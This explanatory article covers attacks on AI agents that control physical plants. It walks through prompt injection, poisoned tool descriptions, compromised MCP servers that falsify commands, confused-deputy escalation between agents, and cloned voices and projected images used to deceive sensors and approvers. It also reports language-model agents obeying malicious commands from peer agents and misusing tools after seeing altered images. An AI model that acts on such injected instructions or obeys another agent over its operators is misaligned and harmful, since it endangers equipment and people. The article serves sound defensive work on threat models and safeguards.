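# Deepfake and tool-mediated attacks on AI agents in cyber-physical systems: threat models and proposed defences

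## What does an AI agent do in a physical system, and how does it get its information?

In a cyber-physical system (CPS), computers sense and control a physical process, such as a power grid, a factory line or a robot. Engineers have long run these systems with fixed control programs, and more recently have begun to add AI agents, which are language-model systems that repeatedly observe, reason and act by calling tools. A tool is any function that other software offers to the model, such as reading a gauge or changing the position of a valve. Agents can use inputs that a fixed program cannot, such as a camera picture, a spoken message or a technician's note, but an attacker can forge these inputs. Security researchers study what happens when an attacker does this or takes over the software that connects the agent to its tools, and how engineers can contain the damage.

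### The control loop

An agent joins machinery that already runs under automatic control. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the basic arrangement in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor and control industrial equipment, and most of it works in loops. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the water level in a tank, and sends the measurement to a controller. The controller compares the measurement with a setpoint, or target value, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, applies the correction to the process, here the tank and its water. The sensor then measures the new level and the loop repeats. In industry the controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs the control program and drives pumps, valves and motors.

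Operators watch the process and change setpoints through a screen called the human-machine interface. Control loops can also be nested, so that the result of one becomes the setpoint of another. For example, a slow loop may calculate that a tank needs more inflow, while a fast loop holds the valve at the opening that delivers it. According to NIST, the cycle times of these loops range from milliseconds to minutes.

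Protective relays, which disconnect a faulty part of an electrical grid, are among the faster devices in physical systems. NIST lists them among the devices that usually have their own local programming and can act without instructions from the control centre. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a survey by Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026), uses a relay with a 4-millisecond cycle as an example of a device that cannot wait for a slow security check. One such check looks for traces of the small, irregular variation in mains frequency and needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal. The relay completes 3,750 cycles in 15 seconds. A language model that took one second to answer would also be too slow, because it would miss 250 cycles.

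Water is more patient. Take a tank with a normal level of 4.0 m and a high limit of 4.5 m. Its level changes at a rate of

(inflow − outflow) ÷ floor area.

If the floor area is 50 m² and the inflow exceeds the outflow by 50 litres a second (0.05 m³/s), the level rises by one millimetre a second and reaches the limit after 500 seconds (just over eight minutes). That leaves a language model time to answer and a person some time to overrule it.

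### Where agents sit

Engineers commonly describe an industrial site with the Purdue model, which numbers its equipment from level 0 to level 5. Sensors and actuators are at level 0 and PLCs at level 1. Systems at level 2 supervise a single process or line, and those at level 3 supervise the whole site. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other US and foreign agencies, uses these levels to describe where AI operates. Predictive models, which learn from sensor data to spot problems such as a failing pump, typically work at levels 0 to 3. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant. The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety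 decisions" in operational technology, because they can fabricate plausible but false answers.

An agent that changes setpoints therefore works at a lower level than these agencies consider typical. It belongs at level 2 or 3 and sends new targets to a level 1 controller, which handles the millisecond-scale control. The CISA table lists established and potential uses, but does not show how many plants let AI write to their controllers. Hatami and colleagues, by contrast, rate the danger of misleading an agent on the assumption that it "directly mediates sensing and control". Where an agent only writes reports for the business network, the same deception must pass through many more steps before it affects physical equipment.

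In robots, the language model is closer to direct control of the motors. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain that starts with the language model, which serves as the planning module. It receives a command such as "clean the kitchen", along with data from the robot's perception, and breaks the task into steps. A translation module turns the steps into software calls or simple motor commands, which the hardware executes. The robot then observes the outcome and feeds it back to the planning module, which can correct its plan.

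*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides such machines into four layers, from bottom to top: sensors and actuators, operating system and middleware, perception and decision-making, and cloud services. Agents belong to the third layer, as do newer models that take in images and language and output actions directly. With those models, there may be little conventional planning software between a misleading image and a physical movement.

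### The cycle of observing, reasoning and acting

Ordinary software runs the agent's cycle around the model. It assembles the model's input, called the context, from the developer's instructions, the user's task, descriptions of the available tools, the latest readings and a record of earlier steps. The model responds with text. If the text has the form of a tool call, the software executes the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. The model can therefore operate a valve only by writing a request that other software carries out, and its only information about the tank's current state comes from the context.

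An AI agent is less predictable than a PLC, even without an attacker. The CISA guidance notes that engineers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same input does not always produce the same response. Huang and colleagues also report research in which asking a robot to "pick up" a red ball and asking it to "grab" the ball could lead to different behaviour. Anyone measuring the effect of an attack on such a system has to separate it from this normal variation.

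The context also creates a deeper weakness, one that older technologies have shared. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares it with the old telephone network, which carried voices and control commands on the same channel, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. A new signalling system, standard by the 1980s, fixed this by sending commands over a separate channel. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker puts code into an entry meant to hold only data. Programmers can prevent it by telling the database which part of a query is data.

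A language model gives developers no firm way to separate instructions from data. It receives instructions and readings as one sequence of tokens (small units of text) and predicts the next token from all of them together. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give some labels more weight than others, which makes the right response more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025) that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

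Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker places instructions in content the model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. The injection is indirect when the content comes from a document, a tool or the surroundings, such as a sign with a command on it that a robot's camera captures. In the NCSC's description, a developer combines trusted instructions and untrusted content in a single prompt, then treats the response as if the model had kept the two apart. This description is helpful for a plant because its engineers choose which documents and devices to connect.

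A forged reading, by contrast, misleads the agent without putting any rogue instruction in its context. Suppose the water level is 4.0 m but the sensors report 3.5 m. An agent that increases the inflow is doing its job correctly on a false premise. Even a perfect boundary between data and instructions would not stop this attack.

### One exchange through the Model Context Protocol

Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools offered by external servers. The official overview (Model Context Protocol, 2026) distinguishes three components. The host is the AI application. The server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the same machine or remotely. The client connects the host to one server, so a host with three servers runs three clients.

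The client first asks the server for its list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema that defines the expected inputs. For example, one entry might describe a tool that sets the target inflow to the tank in litres per second and takes one number. The host combines the entries from all its servers into a single registry that the model can access, though a host with many servers may load them gradually. The model's context can therefore include text from a server before any tool is called.

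The model next compares the task with the readings and writes a call containing the tool's name and a value, such as 40. The host intercepts the call and routes it through the client to the server. In this case, the server passes the new setpoint to the PLC and sends back a result, which may contain text, images or audio. The host adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues. A result that reads "inflow set to 40 litres per second" is the server's report, not a measurement. The level sensors will show only later whether the water level changed as expected.

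The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs this exchange, recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but the protocol does not dictate how an application involves its users. It requires clients to treat annotations, which are optional properties that describe how a tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security, report that human approval is the primary defence against harmful actions and often the only one. They add that many implementations keep context, metadata and instructions together without strong isolation, which a compromised server would exploit.

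Older descriptions of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) include an opening handshake and a lasting session, but the release of 28 July removed both (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now stands alone, and a client may store a copy of the tool list for a stated time, which is five minutes in the specification's example. The list may still change, and a server notifies only the clients that have asked to be told. The model may therefore receive a different tool description from the one an engineer approved earlier.

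### Two senses of "deepfake"

In the narrow sense, a deepfake is a synthetic image, video or voice made to pass as real. People usually make deepfakes with generative models, which learn from real examples and produce new ones. Diffusion models, now the leading method for many image and video tasks, start from noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. Voice-cloning systems derive a numerical profile of a speaker from recordings and generate new speech to match.

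In their survey, Hatami and colleagues extend the word "deepfake" to text, sensor data and behaviour. Their examples include forged logs, invented temperature readings, imitations of a user's habits and false versions of the 3D point maps that a robot builds with a laser scanner. They call this the next generation of sensor spoofing. In an older replay attack, the intruder plays back recorded readings, whereas a generative model can synthesise new ones that are consistent with the physics of the process. They argue that these synthetic readings get past standard anomaly detectors.

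The wider sense of "deepfake" groups together attacks that share an aim, whichever channel carries the forgery, but need separate evidence. A detector trained on faces can't detect false water-level readings, and a high success rate for cloned voices is no reason to expect the same from forged sensor data. A forger also doesn't always need a generative model, since subtracting half a metre from every reading of the tank's water level might be enough.

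### The water-tank example

In the tank example, the agent supervises the level, which is normally 4.0 m, and must keep it below the high limit of 4.5 m. It reads three level sensors, a camera that shows the tank, voice messages from operators and a maintenance log. It sets the inflow through an MCP tool, and a PLC holds the inflow at that value. If the agent runs its cycle once a minute, the surplus of 50 litres a second assumed above raises the level by 6 cm each cycle. Starting from 4.0 m, the agent has about eight cycles to notice that something is wrong before the level reaches the high limit.

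On an ordinary day, two of the sensors read 4.00 m and 4.01 m, and the third reads 4.10 m. The log has a note that the third sensor is due for recalibration, and an operator has left a message that demand will rise at six. The agent gives the third reading less weight and raises the inflow shortly before six. A plain control loop could have done neither, which is the reason for using an agent. But a false note in the log could just as easily lead the agent to disregard an accurate sensor.

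| Place of entry | What the agent normally receives | How false information gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Level sensors | Three readings in metres | An attacker alters a reading at the sensor or on its way to the agent |
| Camera | A picture of the tank | An attacker substitutes a fabricated or old picture, or places written words in view |
| Voice messages | Speech from an operator | An attacker clones the operator's voice |
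| Maintenance log | Technicians' notes | An attacker adds a false entry, or one that contains instructions for the model |
| Tool description | The server's account of what the inflow tool does | Whoever controls the server hides instructions in the text |
| Tool result | Confirmation of the new inflow | The server confirms a change it did not make, or returns instructions with the result |

False information can also outlast the cycle in which it arrived, because the record of earlier steps stays in the context. A compromised server can falsify the agent's commands as well. It might receive a request for 40 litres a second and pass 90 to the PLC, so the water rises even though the agent reasoned correctly.

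How many of these entry points an attacker needs depends on how the system is connected. If an attacker tampers with one sensor, its readings will conflict with those from the other two sensors and with the camera picture. But if one server delivers the sensor readings, the camera picture and the log, an attacker who controls that server can make them all agree.

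## What do the published threat models assume about the attacker?

An attacker who controls one sensor poses a very different threat to the tank from one who controls the whole data server, so researchers have to specify the attacker before they test an attack or a defence. They do this in a threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget, and lists the trusted components, meaning those the attacker cannot change.

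A threat model for the tank might assume an attacker who wants the water to pass 4.5 m without an alarm. They know that the agent compares three sensors, but not which language model it runs on. They can rewrite anything the data server sends, and they have a month and an ordinary computer. They cannot change the PLC, or a float switch that stops the pump at the high limit whatever the agent does. Under these assumptions, the attacker can fool the agent completely but still not cause a flood. If the float switch works through the same data server, it can no longer be trusted, and the tank's safety depends on the agent.

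### Three surfaces and four types of attacker

Hatami and colleagues profile threats near the start of SENTINEL, their procedure for choosing defences. They classify each threat by the surface it crosses, its form and the attacker behind it.

A surface is a place where the agent exchanges information. People give commands and receive answers across the user–agent surface. Agents exchange plans, results and requests across the agent–agent surface. The agent–environment surface covers everything else the agent reads or acts on, including sensors, documents and tools. An operator's voice message to the tank agent crosses the user–agent surface, while the level readings, the maintenance log and the inflow tool belong to the agent–environment surface. If a second agent ran the pumping station that supplies the tank, messages between the two agents would cross the agent–agent surface.

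The attacker may be an opportunist with public tools, a sophisticated adversary who builds custom generative models, an insider who knows the system, or someone who compromises the supply chain by taking over an MCP server or tool provider. The attack may use fake pictures or video, synthetic speech, generated text, imitated behaviour or spoofed sensor signals.

These four types can overlap because they are defined by different attributes. Skill separates the opportunist from the sophisticated adversary, while knowledge defines the insider and access defines the supply-chain attacker. A resentful technician with a public voice-cloning app, for example, would be both an insider and an opportunist. The list also has no separate entry for budget, so an engineer can't use it to estimate how many attempts or months of preparation to expect.

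The designer then estimates four things for each threat. Likelihood depends on how attractive the target is, how easily an attacker can reach it and how much skill that takes. Impact covers injury, disruption, financial loss and legal or reputational consequences. Detection difficulty depends partly on whether sensor noise hides traces of the attack and whether the attacker can adapt to a known detector. The demands of mitigation include computing power, expertise and any delay that the defence adds to a control loop. The designer prioritises threats that are both likely and severe, and may accept a medium-priority threat if the demands of protection outweigh the risk it removes.

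Hatami and colleagues apply the four estimates to nine threats in tables they call registries. The threats include confused deputy attacks, in which someone without a permission tricks a program that has it into using it. Trust exploitation relies on agents accepting each other's plans and results without checking them. In identity spoofing, an attacker poses as a trusted agent or invents several false ones, and in collusion several agents coordinate.

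| Surface | Threat | Capability needed | Likelihood | Impact | Detection difficulty | Mitigation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User–agent | Prompt injection | Low knowledge | High | Severe | High | Medium |
| User–agent | Social engineering | Medium | Elevated | Significant | High | Substantial |
| User–agent | Confused deputy | System-specific | High | Critical | High | High |
| Agent–agent | Trust exploitation | Low | Medium to high | High | High | Medium |
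| Agent–agent | Identity spoofing | Low to moderate | High | High | Moderate | High |
| Agent–agent | Collusion | High | Low to medium | High | High | High |
| Agent–environment | Indirect prompt injection | Low | High | High | High | Medium |
| Agent–environment | Adversarial sensor attack | Medium | Medium | Critical | High | High |
| Agent–environment | Malicious tool interaction | Medium | High | High | High | Medium |

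An engineer who followed these ratings would probably address injected text and malicious tools first, because both are rated high in likelihood and medium in mitigation cost. Sensor attacks would come later because they are rated less likely and cost more to prevent, although their impact is "Critical".

### How much weight the ratings can bear

Hatami and colleagues cite published work for nearly all of these ratings, but the ratings are not measurements, and the paper gives no rule for turning a published result into "High" or "Medium". It describes impact as "Significant", "High", "Severe" or "Critical" without ranking these terms, so a reader can't tell whether a severe prompt injection is worse than a critical sensor attack.

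The detection column is the least useful for setting priorities because eight of the nine threats score "High". According to the accompanying text, social engineering is the hardest to detect on the user–agent surface, yet all three threats on that surface have the same rating. Prompt injection scores "High" in this table but only "Medium" in the survey's later table of text attacks.

The four types of attacker do not reappear in the registries either. The registries instead list a general level of capability, which hides distinctions that matter at a plant. For a malicious tool, "medium" capability could mean a stranger who publishes a tempting server or a supplier who already has one connected to the PLC. The collusion row includes pricing agents that learn to keep prices high without an outside attacker, and a threat model built around an adversary's goal and access is of little use for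 analysing them.

The survey requires prompt injection to be detected within the controller's time limit, which is a matter of milliseconds. This makes sense for a check between a PLC and a fast actuator. But the tank agent runs once a minute, so a filter that took two seconds to examine a maintenance note would delay it very little.

Likelihood also varies from site to site, which the survey's procedure accounts for. Indirect prompt injection is much less likely at a plant where the agent reads only sensor values than at one where it reads emails from suppliers. The registries are therefore more useful as a checklist than as a ranking. An engineer can use the nine rows to look for overlooked entry points, and should then re-estimate the four quantities for the plant in question.

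### What the attacker knows and what they control

The survey by Huang and colleagues classifies attackers mainly by their knowledge of the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the language model's weights and the robot's full set of commands. A grey-box attacker may know which model plans the robot's tasks, but has no access to the motor controllers or hardware safety filters. A black-box attacker can only speak or type to the robot. The survey treats white-box attacks as the most powerful and least practical, and black-box attacks as the most common.

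The number of attempts an attacker can make also matters. Some methods find an effective attack phrase by trying many versions and improving the best ones. Huang and colleagues note that this can be slow and expensive when the attacker has only voice commands to a commercial robot. Success in a laboratory with unlimited queries may therefore be weak evidence that an attack would work for someone who gets five attempts before being noticed.

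However, how much an attacker knows about the model is a poor guide to what they can do. The survey describes an attacker who intercepts the traffic between a robot and a language model in the cloud, and replaces the model's command to stop cleaning with a command to continue. This attacker doesn't need to know the model's weights, so they aren't a white-box attacker, but they can do far more than a black-box attacker who can only talk to the system. Similarly, whoever controls a compromised tool server may know nothing about the model, but can still write text into the model's context and receive its commands.

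Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, instead identify which of the designer's assumptions each attack breaks. Jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules, break the assumption that the robot's goals match the user's. One variant exploits the assumption that a model that refuses a request in words will also refuse to carry it out. Other attacks break the assumption that vision and language agree, or that the surroundings are benign. Older kinds of attack break assumptions including that sensors accurately report the physical state, that disturbances stay within bounds and that clocks are right.

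This list is useful because an engineer can check each assumption against a real system. Ma and colleagues match each of their three classes of attack on language-model robots with a single broken assumption, but the classes are not cleanly separated. They put one method of planting written commands in a robot's view under conflicts between vision and language, and another under manipulation of the surroundings. Their tables of attacks also omit compromised tool servers.

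Their larger argument is that an attacker doesn't need to make the agent issue a forbidden command, because an ordinary command at the wrong time can cause harm. The same action can be safe in one physical state and dangerous in another, and a series of safe steps can lead to an unsafe result. For example, an inflow surplus of 50 litres a second is harmless when the water in the tank is at 3.5 m, but at 4.4 m it raises the water to the high limit in 100 seconds.

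*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) makes the most pessimistic assumptions about the language model. The attacker fully controls the planner and can make it propose any action, invent explanations and change tactics after each refusal. The attacker can also control every unauthenticated input, including camera text, speech, retrieved documents and tool results. The defence is a fixed program outside the model that compares each proposed action with a mission signed by an authorised person.

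They also define the attacker's goal exactly. For a plan, let X = 1 if the robot can execute it, S = 1 if every step passes the safety check, and A = 1 if every step is within the signed mission. Otherwise each value is 0. The attack succeeds when

X × S × (1 − A) = 1.

In their example, a hospital robot has a signed mission to deliver medicine to Nurse Station 101. It reads a notice redirecting all packages to Station 103 and plans a collision-free route there. The new plan is executable and safe, but nobody authorised it. The equivalent at the tank would be an agent that is authorised to hold the water at 4.0 m but raises it to 4.4 m, which is still below the high limit.

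Chepuri and Srivastava are unusually explicit about the attacker's resources. Their cryptographic proofs assume that the attacker's computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in a security parameter (roughly, the key length), which rules out trying every possible key. Their automated search for attacks stops after a set number of rounds. They use "white-box" to mean an attacker who knows the complete policy and how the checks work, but not the secret keys. Huang and colleagues use the term differently, so white-box success rates from the two studies are not comparable.

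| Threat model | How it describes the attacker | Trusted components | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatami and colleagues | Surface, form of attack and four types of attacker | No fixed list; the designer maps trust for each site | Budget, and a link between the four types and the ratings |
| Huang and colleagues | White-, grey- or black-box knowledge | In the grey-box case, motor controllers and hardware safety filters | Low-level perception and motor control, by choice of scope |
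| Ma and colleagues | The assumption that each attack breaks | No fixed list; the aim is to expose misplaced trust | A ranking of attackers by skill or budget, and compromised tool servers |
| Chepuri and Srivastava | Full control of the planner and all unauthenticated inputs | Signing keys, authorisation and safety checks, clock, state estimator and low-level controller | Malicious authorised operators, theft of keys from hardware, and attacks below the state estimator |

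The state estimator in the last row is the software that works out the robot's or plant's current condition from its sensors. Chepuri and Srivastava trust it, so they exclude forged level readings, and their check would pass any authorised inflow change the agent made in response to one. They also assume that nobody can insert commands after the check. For the tank, the check therefore has to sit between the tool server and the PLC, because otherwise a compromised server can change the value after it has been approved.

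Assuming a hostile planner nevertheless has a large advantage, because the engineer no longer has to predict whether the deception will arrive by voice, by a sign or in a tool description. The uncertain likelihood ratings therefore matter less, and the engineer is left with a short list of trusted parts to protect by other means. That list includes an insider who can sign missions, and the scheme of Hatami and colleagues is needed to account for that person as a threat. Feng and colleagues, whose four layers also separate domains of trust, make a similar point about dividing up a robot. They note that a model organised by perception, planning and control describes the task well but omits the cloud and the life cycle of the data.

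### From one agent to the next

When a system has several agents, the output of one becomes an input to another. Suppose the pumping station's agent asks the tank agent for the water level before deciding how much water to send. An attacker who controls the tank agent reports a level of 3.5 m when it is 4.0 m. The message comes from the right agent with valid credentials, and the pumping station's own sensors are intact, but the pumping station's agent sends too much water because it relies on the false reading.

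In a delegated request, by contrast, the attacker wants an action that the compromised agent has no permission to take. Agents can hand tasks to each other through the Agent-to-Agent (A2A) protocol, while each reaches its own tools through MCP. Hatami and colleagues report a warning by Li and others that this combination offers a way around access rules. For example, a maintenance agent that may only read the log could ask the tank agent to raise the inflow. The server would accept the resulting call because the tank agent has that permission, even though the maintenance agent does not. This is the confused deputy again, with an agent instead of a person making the request.

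Researchers knew about such problems before language models arrived. Owoputi and Ray (2022), in *Security of Multi-Agent Cyber-Physical Systems*, trace them to features that make groups of agents useful. Agents act on information from their neighbours, often without a central controller to verify identities, and mobile agents can carry compromised messages to others they meet. An attacker may create fake agents that vouch for each other until honest agents trust them. Voting does not protect the group if the attacker can add voters. For example, six fake agents that report 3.5 m outvote five honest agents that report 4.0 m.

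The evidence that an attack spreads from one agent to others is uneven. Owoputi and Ray cite a mathematical analysis by Mustafa and Modares in which an attack on one agent harms intact agents that its messages can reach. They also cite experiments by Yang and others on a multi-robot system, where intercepting messages could easily disrupt the robots' formation and sometimes cause irreparable loss. Both results concern conventional control, where agents exchange numbers under fixed rules. Hatami and colleagues report that some language-model agents carry out malicious commands from another agent that they would refuse from a person. They do not report how often this happens or how many other agents one compromised agent misled.

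If each misled agent passes the claim to k others, and each accepts it with probability p, one compromised agent misleads kp others on average. After n hand-offs, the newest group contains an average of (kp)ⁿ agents. With three peers and an acceptance rate of one half, that is 1.5 agents after one hand-off and about 3.4 after three. With an acceptance rate of one fifth, the average is 0.6 after one hand-off, and the claim tends to die out. The formula ignores agents that hear the claim twice or check it with each other, but it shows why p is worth measuring and why a demonstration that one agent fooled another once doesn't establish that a fleet is at risk.

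Physical systems offer a check that purely digital ones lack. If the tank's level dropped by half a metre, 25 cubic metres of water must have left it (0.5 m × 50 m²). An agent at the pumping station with its own flow records could check them for that outflow before accepting the claim.

### Is a poisoned tool description a deepfake?

Hatami and colleagues define a textual deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated text that deceives a language model through instructions hidden in tool descriptions, metadata or outside data. This includes tool poisoning, in which the model reads instructions hidden in a tool's description as trusted context. They use "behavioural deepfake" for an imitation of the normal behaviour of an agent or device. Their examples include forged tool responses, false sensor data and malware that disguises its traffic as routine status messages. Under these definitions, almost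 any attack on an agent's inputs would count as a deepfake.

The case for such a broad category is that all these attacks exploit misplaced trust in an input, and the attacker doesn't care which one. If the plant installs a good detector of cloned voices, the attacker can write the same false instruction in the maintenance log, or use both so that each seems to confirm the other. A team that looks only for fake media could miss the false log entry. For visual deepfakes, Hatami and colleagues recommend labelling each thing the agent perceives with its origin and requiring independent support before the agent takes an action with consequences. The same precaution applies to every other channel.

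Cloned voices and poisoned tool descriptions exploit trust in different ways. A cloned voice misrepresents who is speaking. The command might be proper if the operator had given it, and a call back to the operator would expose the fraud. A poisoned tool description may have a genuine origin. It comes from the server that the engineer connected, a person may have written all of it, and a digital signature on it would be valid. The mistake is to let the agent take instructions from a tool supplier's text, and the remedy is to give that text no authority over what the agent does.

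A false sensor reading can pass both of these tests. If someone warms a thermometer by hand, it is still the genuine device and still authorised to report a temperature, but the value is wrong. To detect the error, the engineer has to compare the value with other sensors or with the physics of the process. Chepuri and Srivastava's design includes part of this distinction. Its labels record where a value entered the system and limit what it may change, but do not certify that it is true.

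The detection methods in the survey by Hatami and colleagues also differ by type of deepfake. For video, the survey lists methods such as measuring a pulse from slight changes in skin colour. For speech, it lists networks trained on audio, and for behavioural deepfakes, tests of whether the data fit the expected pattern or the laws of physics. No method appears on more than one list, so the broad category does not help an engineer choose a detector, though it does help in looking for inputs that an attacker could exploit.

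## Can fabricated images and voices fool the agent, and can detectors catch them?

An attacker can show the tank agent false images by replacing the camera's stream before it reaches the agent or by putting something false in front of the lens. Similarly, an attacker can replace an operator's message with a forged recording or play a cloned voice through a loudspeaker to a genuine microphone. An attacker can instead deceive the person who instructs the agent or approves its actions, so that this person gives it a genuine but harmful command.

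Each of these routes gets past different precautions. Encryption between the camera and the agent makes the stream harder to replace, but it doesn't stop an attacker from holding a photograph in front of the lens. Neither encryption nor a better camera helps if a cloned voice on the telephone persuades the operator to approve a higher inflow.

### Replacing the stream

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) added lung cancer to some CT scans and removed it from others. They used a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one generates images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Their system takes milliseconds to generate tissue that fits the surrounding scan. Three expert radiologists and a leading diagnostic AI were all highly susceptible to the altered scans. In a covert penetration test, the researchers also intercepted and altered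 scans in a working hospital network.

The radiologists first read scans without knowing that anyone had tampered with them, and later read scans after a warning. According to *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021), even after the warning they misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added cancer and 87% of those with cancer removed. Three readers are a small sample, but the difference makes sense, because a warned expert can closely examine a suspicious growth but not one that has been removed. At a plant, a leak that an attacker has edited out of an image would probably be harder to catch than one edited in.

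An attacker who controls the tank's data server could also send yesterday's picture. A detector of synthetic images would pass it because a real camera took it. To catch the substitution, the plant needs evidence of when the picture was taken, such as a signature that covers the time.

### Showing a false scene to a genuine camera

Much of the work on this route concerns driver-assistance systems, which use cameras to find road signs, vehicles and pedestrians. *bAdvertisement* (2022) defines a phantom as a two-dimensional representation of an object that triggers an unwanted reaction from such a system. *Ghost Attack* (2026) summarises earlier work by Nassi and others, who projected images of pedestrians or road signs into a vehicle's surroundings, where its vision system identified them as real objects. A camera records a scene in two dimensions, so a pedestrian and a good picture of one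 can look almost the same. Higher resolution does not solve this, because a sharper camera also captures the fake in more detail.

Projection requires equipment near the road, but *bAdvertisement* describes an attack that doesn't. The attacker breaks into a printing company's network and hides a road sign in an advertisement before it is printed. A driver-assistance system then detects the sign on the finished poster, though the printers and drivers don't notice it.

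*PHANTOM* (2025) uses anamorphic images, which are distorted pictures that look right only from a particular angle. It reports a success rate above 90%, which measures how often the attack deceives perception, not how often a vehicle would crash. It also says the attack works in different weather and lighting and against different object detectors, including ones whose workings the attacker doesn't know. *Ghost Attack* applies a 19th-century optical illusion to face recognition. The illusion appears in free space, and the attacker needs no access to the person they imitate, the recognition model or its hardware.

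In all these cases, the camera accurately records a deceptive scene. A detector looking for traces of synthesis in the file may therefore find none, and the camera's digital signature would be valid. A distance sensor is more useful because a flat image has the wrong depth. Hatami and colleagues rate combining a camera with a laser scanner as highly suitable for physical systems, though expensive. They also warn that combining sensors is not enough if the attacker can coordinate deception of them all.

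The tank's camera is in some ways easier to deceive than a car's. It always films the same scene from the same place, so an attacker has time to align a photograph with its view. But the attacker has to reach the camera, and a site fence may prevent that.

### Cloned voices

*LJ-Spoof* (2026) reports that open-source systems can clone a voice from a reference recording of 5 to 10 seconds and produce convincing speech within minutes. A short voicemail greeting may therefore be enough to imitate an operator.

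Many tests of cloned speech target speaker verification, software that compares a voice with a stored profile and produces a similarity score. In *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* (2025), researchers cloned each participant's voice under four conditions, from a single reference sentence to a profile taken from the very sentence they wanted to imitate. Every clone scored above 0.70 on a current verification model, which shows that the clones resembled their targets. But the researchers used the score to check that their fakes were good enough for a dataset. Real systems set their own thresholds, so the result doesn't show how many of the clones they would accept.

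Other experiments come closer to an actual break-in. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026) cites work by Chen and others in which synthetic speech got past voice authentication on WeChat, a messaging service, and Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) lists a 2022 attack called PhyTalker, which adds short speech sounds while the attacker talks. Played through the air to a real-time recognition system, it succeeded in 85% of targeted attempts without access to the model. Human mimicry is much weaker. In a 2013 experiment listed in the same survey, professional impersonators raised the share of wrongly accepted voices only from 9.03% to 11.61%.

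If the tank agent's software converts voice messages to text before the model reads them, the model receives only the words, so any check on the speaker must happen before transcription. Without that check, an attacker doesn't need a cloned voice, because a stranger's request to raise the inflow produces the same text as the operator's.

### Deceiving the person in charge

People don't reliably notice cloned voices either. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Barrington and others as evidence that listeners are barely better than chance at detecting short cloned clips. Hatami and colleagues point out that a deepfake can therefore persuade a human approver to allow an unsafe action. Fraudsters have already deceived office staff this way, in one case with a fake video meeting that led to a $25 million transfer.

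This weakens the human approval that many MCP applications rely on. Suppose the agent proposes a higher inflow because a false picture shows the tank half empty, and the operator checks the proposal against the same picture. The operator will probably agree, so the approval adds almost no protection. If the operator reads a mechanical gauge at the tank, the attacker has to falsify that as well.

### Would a language model notice?

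Modern language models can examine pictures, so an agent might detect a fake without a separate program. In *LLMs Are Not Yet Ready for Deepfake Image Detection*, Tariq, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on real and manipulated faces, without giving them any examples first. The fakes included swapped faces, faces with altered expressions or movements, and entirely synthetic faces. The models gave coherent explanations and noticed superficial flaws, but were too unreliable to serve as detectors on their own.

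Developers have since replaced the mid-2025 models, so the result may not hold for current ones. *VendorBench-100* (2026) still treats this as an open empirical question. It compares models from seven families with commercial and open-source detectors, using the same measures for all.

In both tests, the model was asked directly to judge authenticity. An agent in use has a different task, such as reading the water level, and may never consider whether the picture is real. Hatami and colleagues report that deliberately altered images have led language-model agents to misuse their tools, which suggests that the danger extends beyond wrong descriptions, but they give no success rate.

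The hospital experiment deceived radiologists and a diagnostic AI, the road experiments concerned vehicle vision, and most of the voice experiments attacked identity checks. None of the experiments described here used a fabricated image or a cloned voice against a language-model agent running industrial equipment. They show that such forgeries can deceive the components that supply an agent's information, but not how often a deceived agent would change a setpoint.

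### How detectors work

Most image detectors are neural networks trained on labelled real and fake pictures. Some look for visible flaws, such as a blurred edge where a swapped face meets the original head. Others separate the picture into coarse patterns and fine detail, because generators often leave unusual regularities in the detail. *FreqMamba*, a small network, combines the two approaches. Maps of the areas that influenced its decisions showed that they were mainly along the edge of the swapped face, around the eyes and on the cheeks.

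A pulse detector requires video because it relies on the slight change in skin colour with each heartbeat. The software averages the colour of several patches of skin in every frame and looks for a shared rhythm. Very short clips provide little data for this, since a five-second clip contains only five beats at 60 beats a minute.

Detectors of fake speech commonly start from a spectrogram, a chart of the energy at each frequency over time. Synthesis can distribute this energy unnaturally or leave inconsistencies in phase, the relative timing of the sound waves. If there is also video of the speaker, software can compare the lip movements with the sounds. For example, the lips must close for a "p" or a "b", and a fake that combines separately made audio and video may get this wrong.

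A plant can also check whether a caller is live by asking them to repeat a random phrase. This exposes a prepared recording, but an attacker could still pass by using software that converts their speech into the operator's voice in real time.

Most of these methods are no use for the tank's camera. The pulse and lip tests need a person in the picture, so they would be useful only if operators contacted the plant by video. Detectors that search for generation artefacts could still be applied to images of the tank, but many of them were trained on faces.

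### Scores outside the laboratory

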